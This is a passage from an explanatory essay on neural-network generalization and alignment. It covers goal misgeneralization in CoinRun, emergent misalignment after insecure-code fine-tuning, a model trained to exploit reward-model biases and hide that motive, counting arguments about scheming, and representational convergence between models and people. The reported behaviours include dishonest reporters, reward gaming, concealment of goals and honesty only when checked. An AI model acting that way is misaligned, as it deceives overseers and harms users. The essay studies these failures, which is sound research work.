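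Another approach is to reward a property that only the honest reporter seems to have. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend strongly on the predictor's internal state, since the simulator needs only the actions and the video. But a dishonest reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state without being any more honest.

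Even a rare disagreement between the two reporters is dangerous if the system searches for plans. Suppose it compares a million plans, ten of which fool the camera. Those ten are only 0.001% of the plans, but if their videos look best, the system will choose one of them every time. In terms of the disagreement bound, the search makes these cases 100,000 times as common as they are among all the plans.

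### A game in which the coin was always on the right

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided early experimental evidence that a trained system can learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to obtain reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test, it was in a random place the agent could reach.

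The agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, as distinct from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the raw success rate is a misleading measure of whether an agent pursues the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

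The goals "reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" all lead to the same behaviour in the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found evidence of the last two in different parts of one system. Their training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no significant difference to them. The researchers then built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right, away from where the critic's estimates were highest.

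The researchers also defined what it means for an agent's path τ to be goal-directed. They compare two explanations of the path:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R
p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over fixed policies d that pursue no goal

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or policy. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low but p_agt is larger than p_dev. On a small grid where the researchers could calculate both, a path to the reward's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a path that went wrong because the agent started from an unfamiliar square. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get more complex.

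In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins throughout the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location.

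An agent can also learn to treat a useful means as a goal. In another maze, the agent got its reward only for opening chests, and needed a key for each one. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

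Language models start with far more knowledge than a game-playing agent, and a small amount of further training can change their behaviour in situations that the training examples never mention. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

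The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they chose in advance.

The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "put security flaws in code", and a broad one, "harm the user". Betley and colleagues tested whether the apparent reason for the code mattered. They trained other models on the same insecure code, but changed the requests to give a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated purpose explains the assistant's behaviour, so there is no need to assume malice.

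Dubiński and colleagues later found that the stated purpose had not fully prevented the problem. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the same questions came with text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned. The rate was 0.3% for GPT-4o and almost zero for GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code.

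Mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the researchers told it to write its answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. Its answers were harmless when users said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when users said they were bored on a fishing trip.

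One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a kind of character the model had already learned to imitate. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and after reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer. Strengthening an internal feature they call a "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text related to similar features in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

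If this explanation is right, the broad misbehaviour comes partly from generalizing much as people do. Someone who learns that a programmer secretly puts security flaws in his clients' software will expect him to be dishonest in other ways too. The model may have learned this association from human writing and applied it to its own outputs. Nobody would endorse the result, so sharing a human bias about character would have made the model's generalization match what people endorse less closely.

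Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The closer the prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such pattern. Rewriting the same content from one format to another, such as from advice to code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. These results are strong evidence against a complete change of character, but they are compatible with a character that appears only in some contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results.

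The effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it with one random seed but not the other. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four models it tested, including two open models above that size. The misbehaviour usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven cases that Schreiber and Goldstein found in open models, stopping training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code.

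Some apparent findings about lasting change may come from superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately. A single misalignment rate can also make two models falsely appear to have learned the same goal. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

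### A model trained to please its judge

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models can have biases, such as a preference for some irrelevant detail. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have the hidden goal of exploiting such biases. Its training data included fictional research that listed biases, and further training taught the model to act on some of these but not others.

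Lindsey and colleagues, who later examined this model's internal features, report that it also increasingly acted on the biases it had never practised. One was that reward models supposedly prefer poems with an extra final verse about the poem itself. Another was that they prefer responses that tell people to call 9-1-1 whenever a conversation concerns the law, and the model added this advice to a list of top law schools. A general tendency to please the reward model would explain this behaviour, but separate habits for each trained bias would not. The model also concealed its motives when asked, because the researchers had penalized it for mentioning the biases.

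Lindsey and colleagues tested 100 short conversations, and one feature representing the biases was active in all of them. When they removed the labels marking the human's and assistant's turns, it was active in only one. Inhibiting this feature and several related ones cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. It also cut the share of answers about law schools that mentioned 9-1-1 from 42% to 6%.

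A learned habit also contributed to the model's behaviour, alongside the general tendency. When asked for the best ingredient in soup, the model answered "chocolate", in line with a bias it had practised. Most of the support for this answer came from recipe features, through a direct route that bypassed the bias features. But suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so the more general goal had contributed to the answer as well as the habit.

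The researchers built this goal into the model on purpose, and the fictional research described the biases the model never practised. The experiment shows that a network rewarded for a few behaviours can learn a general goal that covers others. It does not measure how often ordinary training produces such goals.

### Whether predicting people gives a system their motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a network trained on human data won't necessarily acquire human motives, even if shared biases suggest that it will acquire human tendencies. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe an actress who learns to predict what every drunk in a bar will say without becoming drunk herself. If she did become drunk, she would start to confuse one drunk with another,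 and a process that rewarded accurate predictions would correct her.

A language model has a similar task, since it has to predict many different people. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that people often predict someone's anger by feeling a little of it themselves. This works because human brains share the same basic structure, which a language model does not have at the start of its training. They conclude that a model's kind words are a performance produced by some other process, which need not be human at all.

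In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a superintelligent system will know what people want but won't care. They would therefore expect a model to predict human moral ratings almost perfectly, so such results cannot count against their argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for systems trained only to predict text, before developers train them to behave consistently as one helpful character. They would regard the result of this further training as a more polished performance, but the difference between a performance and a real character is dangerous only if something other than the character determines what the system does in some situations. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith agrees that the concern has force but finds it less worrying, especially for systems of intermediate capability, mainly because people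 do not need to build systems with long-term goals that would be safe to pursue to the extreme.

### Whether the number of possible goals matters

A separate argument for pessimism relies on counting. As *Counting arguments in AI safety* explains, it starts from a set with many more Xs than Ys and concludes that an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Here, the set is the many goals that would lead a system to behave well in training, and only a few of them are goals that people would want it to have.

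Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this reasoning. They dispute the claim that counting possible goals shows that scheming is likely, where a system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Training does not pick a goal at random from a list, and they point out that a similar argument would imply that networks cannot generalize at all. Yet the clock-arithmetic networks of Zhong and colleagues got all the sums left out of training right, even though any ten of those sums have 59^10, or about 500 quadrillion, possible sets of answers, only one of which is correct.

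A simple formula shows what counting leaves out. Suppose that N bad goals fit the training data as well as one good goal does. If training favours the good goal by a weight g and each bad goal by a weight b, then

odds of a bad goal = N × b / g

If there are a million bad goals and training favours each one a billionth as strongly as the good goal, the odds of a model learning a bad goal rather than the good one are only 1 to 1,000. The odds rise to 4 to 1 if there is just one bad goal but training favours it four times as strongly as the good one.

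The careful version of the counting argument allows for this, because it applies only if there is no strong reason to expect a good goal. One reply to Belrose and Pope is that researchers found reliable ways to make networks generalize only after seeing them fail, and may not see such failures in a system that hides its goals.

The CoinRun agents behaved consistently across random seeds, which suggests that training strongly favoured "move right" over the many other goals that fit the data. This supports Belrose and Pope's view of training, but the favoured goal was still the wrong one. Research on emergent misalignment suggests something similar. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule to look for models that fit the narrow training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. It found no strong examples, although other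 training methods might produce them.

So even if Belrose and Pope are right that counting arguments provide no evidence of bad goals, that doesn't give us a reason to expect good ones. Such a reason would have to come from what training favours, and the shared-bias argument is one attempt to provide it.

### Observations that would help settle the dispute

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for not presenting a theory that data could refute, but their position does imply some tests. If an alien process produces the humanlike behaviour, capable models should show stable preferences that match no character in their training text, and these should become clearer as inputs become less familiar. Preferences that remained recognizably human on very unfamiliar inputs would count against their view. So far, emergent misalignment fits it poorly, since the features involved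 seem to come from human stories about villains. But Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an alien process could also imitate a villain.

Belrose and Pope's position makes it important to measure what training favours. Researchers could train many copies of a language model on data that fit both an intended goal and a plausible rival, then test the copies where the goals conflict. If nearly all of them pursued the intended goal, and did so for many different rivals, that would be strong evidence about which goals training favours, which the counting argument lacks. If the copies pursued many different unintended goals, the number of possible goals would matter after all. If they consistently pursued the same wrong goal, as in CoinRun, Belrose and Pope would still be right about counting, but the case for optimism would be weaker.

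Another useful test would train a model only on questions that its human checker can answer, then give it information that the checker lacks. The model would be behaving like the direct translator if it used this information in its answer, and like the simulator if it gave the checker's mistaken answer. An honest answer would be less informative if the model could recognize the test, because a system whose only goal was approval would also answer honestly when it expected someone to check.

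### Where the comparison with arithmetic breaks down

When a language model gets a forty-digit sum wrong, everyone can agree on the right answer, and a short program can compute it. Questions of value don't have agreed answers to check a model against. For example, people disagreed about some of the reworded moral scenarios.

Suppose that 60% of people give one answer to such a question and 40% give the opposite. Two random people will then agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer will agree with a random person 60% of the time, so it will seem more typical than a person does, even though it disagrees with 40% of people.

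The difference between the two reporters also becomes less clear. In the vault, the diamond's location doesn't depend on what the checker believes. But whether a subtle kind of persuasion counts as manipulation may depend on what people would conclude if they fully understood it. A translator would then have to report the judgement of an imaginary, better-informed checker. Someone has to decide who that checker is, how much she knows and how long she reflects, and people with different values may decide differently.

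In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to pursue lines. Training did not distinguish the goal's colour from its shape, and a designer who had never considered which mattered might not know which they wanted.

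## Evidence that humans and networks converge on similar representations

Many of the failures described so far came from small networks or narrow training data, so they may become rarer as training improves. Longer training sometimes replaces memorized cases with a general method. Networks trained separately on different data also represent many things in similar ways, as they would if the structure of the world led every capable learner to similar concepts. If this is also true of people, networks may come to share enough human biases to generalize as people do.

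### When a general method replaces memorization

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks sometimes begin to generalize long after fitting their training data perfectly, which researchers call grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition that wraps round at 113, using about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

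By the end of training, the network was adding by the Clock method, with five circles. Knowing this, the researchers could look for the method in earlier copies of the network. They removed the waves belonging to those five circles from a copy's outputs and checked how well it still fitted the training pairs. The fit would get much worse if the copy relied on the circles, but would be mostly unaffected if it relied on memory.

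For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training pairs and did not use the circles. From then until epoch 9,400, the Clock circuit formed and gradually took over the training pairs, but the error on unseen pairs hardly changed. Over the next 4,600 epochs, the memorized solution faded and the error on unseen pairs suddenly fell. Test scores alone would therefore not have revealed the general method while it was forming.

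Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it back up. Their settings shrank each weight by 0.1% per epoch, so a weight that the examples did not push back up would fall to 37% of its size in 1,000 epochs and to 1% in about 4,600. The finished Clock circuit fits the training pairs with smaller weights than the memorized solution does, so weight decay favours the circuit. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok.

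*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related account by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, in which training favours the more efficient of two circuits, one that memorizes and one that is general. In a simplified version, memorizing takes m units of weight per sum, while the general circuit takes g units however many sums there are. The general circuit therefore uses less weight once the training set has more than g/m sums. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that has grokked would go back to memorizing if it continued training on too few examples. They confirmed this reversal, which they call ungrokking.

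Grokking is good evidence that training can replace a patchwork, but weaker evidence that the replacement will be the human rule. Weight decay favours whichever solution fits the training data with the smallest weights, and in modular addition that solution happened to give the intended answers. The CoinRun agents also learned a simple, general policy, but it was to move right rather than to get the coin.

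It is also unclear how often grokking happens outside small experiments. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers had observed it in only a limited number of classification tasks, though not only in transformers. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a replacement in the language model Pythia-6.9B and found that training kept adding to its arithmetic heuristics instead. One possible reason is that Nanda's network had fitted its training pairs almost perfectly before weight decay removed the memorized solution, whereas Pythia got only 43% of the arithmetic questions right. A language model also uses the same weights for many other tasks, so the solution that training favours overall may not include an exact method for addition.

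### Comparing what two models treat as similar

A network represents each input as a list of numbers, the activations in one of its layers. Two networks may have lists of different lengths, and the numbers at the same position may not correspond, so researchers compare which inputs have similar lists within each network.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used a measure based on nearest neighbours. For each picture i, they found the k pictures closest to it in model A, which form the set N_A(i), and did the same for model B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

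score = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k, summed over all n pictures

If four of the ten pictures closest to a photograph of a Labrador are the same in both models, that photograph contributes 0.4.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and objective. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented images more similarly to one another than models that did badly. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models only the captions. The better the language model was, the more often captions with similar representations belonged to pictures with similar representations in the vision models.

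The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this comparison, pictures and text are the shadows, and the networks are learning to represent the world behind them. The idea resembles Wentworth's natural abstractions, but Huh and colleagues give different reasons for it. A model that must perform many tasks has fewer possible solutions than one that performs a single task, larger models are more likely to reach the best solution, and a bias towards simplicity narrows the choice further.

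They also prove a version of the claim for an idealized world made up of separate events. The proof concerns networks that learn to distinguish things that occur close together from things paired at random. Under its assumptions, the similarity such a network assigns to a and b approaches, up to a constant,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose that 1% of scenes contain snow, 1% contain a sledge and 0.5% contain both. Snow and sledges then occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 50. A network that learned from photographs and one that learned from descriptions would both arrive at this value if every photograph and every description captured the whole scene.

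Real photographs and descriptions leave things out. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that text may not convey what a total solar eclipse is like, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". In their experiment, more detailed captions made the language models' representations more similar to those of the vision models, as the theory predicts.

The similarity between language and vision models was still low, reaching only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or poor alignment. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The chance level is somewhat higher in practice because the researchers searched for the best-matching pair of layers. A score of 0.16 is still far above chance, but more than eight of every ten neighbours were different.

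### How much of the convergence survives correction

Some measures of similarity give high scores to unrelated representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. Wide networks use more numbers to represent each input, which makes chance matches more likely when the sample of inputs is small. Deep networks have more layers, so a search for the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to find a high score by chance. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, and can therefore seem to converge when they do not.

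The researchers estimated the chance level by shuffling the captions so that they no longer went with their pictures, then repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold τ that shuffled data would exceed only about 5% of the time and rescaled the original score s:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

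Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and tested how closely each pair's similarity tracked the language model's ability. One similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the full pattern of similarities between all the inputs. Its correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, and the corrected scores did not rise systematically with model size. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are.

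This is a smaller claim than the original. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the theory behind the Platonic hypothesis implies that distances should agree too. Distances also matter for generalization. Two learners may agree that a Labrador's closest neighbours are other dogs, then a wolf, then a fox. If someone points to the Labrador and gives it an unfamiliar name, the learners still have to decide how far the name extends, and one may include the wolf while the other does not.

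The contrast between neighbours and distances may be less clear-cut, because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) observes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify which differences between representations count. Two sufficiently wide networks will match on a small sample, whatever they have learned, if any reversible linear transformation is allowed, but networks of different designs will almost never match if all distances must be equal.

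Other critics accept that models' representations converge but question what they converge to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence of convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on this question. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations cannot converge to events in the world, because events are not representations. For alignment, it matters more whether models' representations also converge with people's. Huh and colleagues offer some evidence that they do. Language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, and the researchers recovered roughly the same arrangement by analysing which colours occur together in photographs.

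### Human-like representations and learning from few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked whether vision models with more human-like representations learn better. They define alignment as the share of questions of the form "is a closer to b than to c?" on which the model and people agree. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object by answering such questions, and a student with a different sense of similarity misinterprets a share ε of the answers. The number of answers the student needs is then multiplied by at least

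1 / [1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)]

With ε = 0.1, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly aligned student, and with ε = 0.3, about 8.4 times as many. At ε = 0.5, the answers contain no usable information. Above 0.5, learning becomes easier again because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them. The theory predicts a U-shaped relationship between alignment and learning, with the worst learning at medium alignment.

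Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether vision models generalize better when their representations are more aligned with people's. They compared 491 models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. On photographs chosen because they fool most image networks, the five models most aligned by one measure averaged 59.9% accuracy, the five closest to average alignment 10.3%, and the five least aligned 30.9%. The relationship across all the models was much weaker than in these extreme groups. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well models learned new categories from one example each. Its correlations with accuracy on difficult photographs, sketches and artistic renditions were at most 0.24, or less than 6% of the variation.

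The theory alone cannot easily explain the low end of the U. A model whose similarity judgements were unrelated to human ones would agree with people on about half of the questions, which is where the theory predicts the worst learning. But all the models of the BEiT design had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. Unless they systematically reverse human judgements, they must have some other advantage. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for good generalization but not necessary.

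### Training networks on human similarity judgements

If human-like representations help, developers can try to produce them. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) started from data in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. The researchers adjusted the representations of one large vision model until it predicted these choices about as well as possible. They then used this model to predict the odd one out in many more triplets, drawn from ImageNet, and trained other vision models to reproduce its predictions.

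They tested the results on new judgements from 473 people. Guessing would score 33%.

| Comparison | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models could score higher than people because the test compared each answer with the majority choice, and individuals often disagree with it. The largest gain was for broad categories. One of the original models placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours and textures. After training, it placed them near other animals, so a learner using its representations would be more likely to extend "animal" from a lizard to a fish than to a leaf.

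The models also became uncertain about more of the comparisons that people found hard. For broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. In 32 of 40 tests, the models improved at learning categories from one labelled example of each. Their accuracy on photographs that fool most networks rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

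These results are the best evidence in this area that developers can give a network a human bias and improve its generalization. However, the tests of how closely the networks matched people mostly used similarity judgements, as the training did. The tests of generalization measured correct labels, and a model can get more labels right without choosing as people would.

### People and networks learning from the same pictures

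*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices directly. In one task, 91 people had to work out which of two dinosaurs would like each of 120 pictured objects. The correct answer depended on one hidden feature, such as how metallic the object was. In another task, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures to earn points, and the number of points also depended on a hidden feature. No picture appeared twice, so participants had to generalize on every trial.

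The researchers took representations from 86 networks. For each trial, they fitted a linear rule to a network's representations of the pictures a participant had already seen, used it to predict the correct answer for the next one, and measured how well these predictions accounted for the participant's choice. All but one of the networks did better than chance. CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second.

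In the first task, 16 networks predicted people's choices better than the features that determined the correct answers did, and seven did so in the second. Those networks must have captured something about how people depart from the correct answers, which is stronger evidence of similarity than shared success. Shared success still explains part of the match, since networks that learned the tasks better also tended to predict people better, with a correlation of 0.73.

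Demircan and colleagues also tested networks that had been trained to be more human-like using three methods. None of the methods consistently made the networks better at predicting people's choices, and DreamSim made them worse. The other two raised average accuracy on the tasks, so training on human data can make a network more accurate without making its choices more like people's. One of those two was an earlier method from Muttenthaler's group. The study did not test the group's newer method, which might do better.

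How well a network predicts people's choices also depends on how it resembles them. Networks that judged the similarity of pictures as people do tended to predict people's choices better (a correlation of 0.35 in a test on separate pictures), but those that relied on the same parts of a picture as people tended to predict them worse (−0.48).

### Two reviews of how people and machines generalize

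Reviews of the wider literature seem to disagree about how similar people and machines are. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization* concludes that AI systems use the same mechanisms as people, namely simple rules, comparison with familiar objects, and abstract rules. Neuroscience News' *Why Humans Adapt Faster Than AI* quotes Barbara Hammer, who co-wrote a review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as saying that machines generalize differently from people.

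Much of this disagreement comes from the level of description. The first review also finds that people and AI systems differ in how they abstract patterns from examples and apply them to new objects, the process that determines their answers. It reports that because of this difference, machines often generalize better than people. People prefer simple generalizations even when these are not ideal, so a more accurate machine may answer differently from people. Whether that counts against matching generalization depends on whether people would accept the machine's answer once they saw it.

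### From similar representations to similar answers

Two systems can have identical representations and still use them differently. Suppose a person and a network both describe each picture of an animal with two numbers, how cat-like its shape is and how cat-like its fur is. If their numbers are the same, every measure of representational similarity gives a perfect score. In ordinary photographs of cats and elephants, either number is enough to tell the animals apart. If the person relies on shape and the network on fur, they will agree about all those photographs but disagree about a cat with elephant skin.

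The direct translator and the human simulator in the diamond example could differ in the same way, since both could use the same predictor. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly criticizes the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that researchers need to examine how a representation functions in the whole system.

Demircan and colleagues supplied the linear decision rule themselves, so their results indicate that the representations contain enough information to predict human choices fairly well, but not that the networks would make those choices if they learned the task on their own.

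Models can also converge on one another without converging on people. In Geirhos and colleagues' study of error consistency, image networks shared more mistakes with one another than people shared with one another, but few with people. Some of the similarity between models may come from their common design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Both scores may be partly due to chance similarity of the kind Gröger and colleagues corrected for. If shared architecture explains much of the resemblance between models, that resemblance is no reason to expect them to resemble human brains, which have a different architecture.

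Developers' choices may also cause convergence. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning and performance, which could make models' representations more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. This convergence might stop if developers began to train systems mainly for tasks that people do badly.

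## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from a model's internals

Two systems can follow different rules even if they have similar representations or give the same answers in training. Examining the computation that produces a network's answers might reveal which rule it follows. To test this, researchers have examined networks' internals, predicted how the networks would behave on unfamiliar inputs, and checked the predictions. Such predictions are useful only if they are more accurate than ones that are easier to make, such as those based on a network's design or its confidence in its answers.

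### Two rules for strings of brackets

Li and colleagues, who trained the 79 question-forming transformers described earlier, did most of their work on a simpler task. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j characters of a string of length n. Two rules fit all the training examples:

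counting rule: true if o(n) = c(n)
nesting rule: true if o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j

The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket.

A running balance, which rises by 1 at each opening bracket and falls by 1 at each closing one, shows how the two rules classify the string `())(()`. The balance goes 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. It ends at zero, so the string is true under the counting rule. But it drops below zero at the third character, so the string is false under the nesting rule.

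Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule.

| String | Where it appears | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Training | True | True | True |
|)) | Training | False | False | True |
|)(() | Test only | True | False | True |
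| ))(( | Test only | True | False | False |

The researchers trained models with one, two or three layers, at two widths and three strengths of weight decay. For each combination, they trained 15 models with different starting weights and orders of examples. All 270 models correctly labelled at least 99% of unseen strings that were like those in training. On the test-only strings, 66 models gave the counting rule's answer every time, while 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time. Many others, especially those with three layers, fell in between. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples could move a model's score by more than 90 percentage points.

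### A rule that appears only on new inputs

Eighteen models labelled a new string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one, which neither rule predicts. This first-symbol rule would have scored only about 75% in training, because it gets every true string right but only half of the false ones. The models scored at least 99% there, so they must have used a different method on familiar strings.

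Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, when it was a useful first guess, and that the models later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. Many one-layer models that ended up counting seem to have passed through a similar phase. All 18 first-symbol models had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Weight decay might have removed the leftover circuit.

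This is a worse problem than telling plus from quus. Quus fits every sum the person has done, but the rule these models followed on new strings did not fit even their training data, so listing all the rules that fit the data would not have revealed it.

### Attention patterns that forecast the nesting rule

Each attention head in a transformer divides its attention among the characters of the string. Li and colleagues looked for heads that separated the characters where the running balance is negative from all the others. In `()))`, the balance is negative at the third and fourth characters, so such a head gives both of them more attention than either of the first two, or gives both less. The researchers required this pattern in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of character. The counting rule does not use this information, so a model with such a head seemed more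 likely to follow the nesting rule.

The forecast worked fairly well. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head gave the nesting rule's answer to most of the new strings. However, only 68% of the models that did so had a detectable head, so the method missed the rest.

The researchers also compared this forecast with one based only on a model's depth, width and weight decay. They measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. On models set aside for testing, the heads scored 0.85 and the design settings 0.95. The heads predicted better for unfamiliar designs. When the researchers set aside every model with a particular depth and weight decay, the heads scored 0.73 and the design settings 0.54, close to guessing.

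For the question-forming transformers, the researchers looked for heads that put more than 20% of their attention on the main-clause auxiliary just before the question began. All 79 models had the same design, so design could not explain their differences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences. Those models made up 85% of all that favoured the rule, so about 53 of the 79 favoured it overall. Predicting the rule for every model would have been right about 67% of the time, and predicting it just for models with such a head would have raised this only to about 72%.

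### Heads that work against the rule they predict

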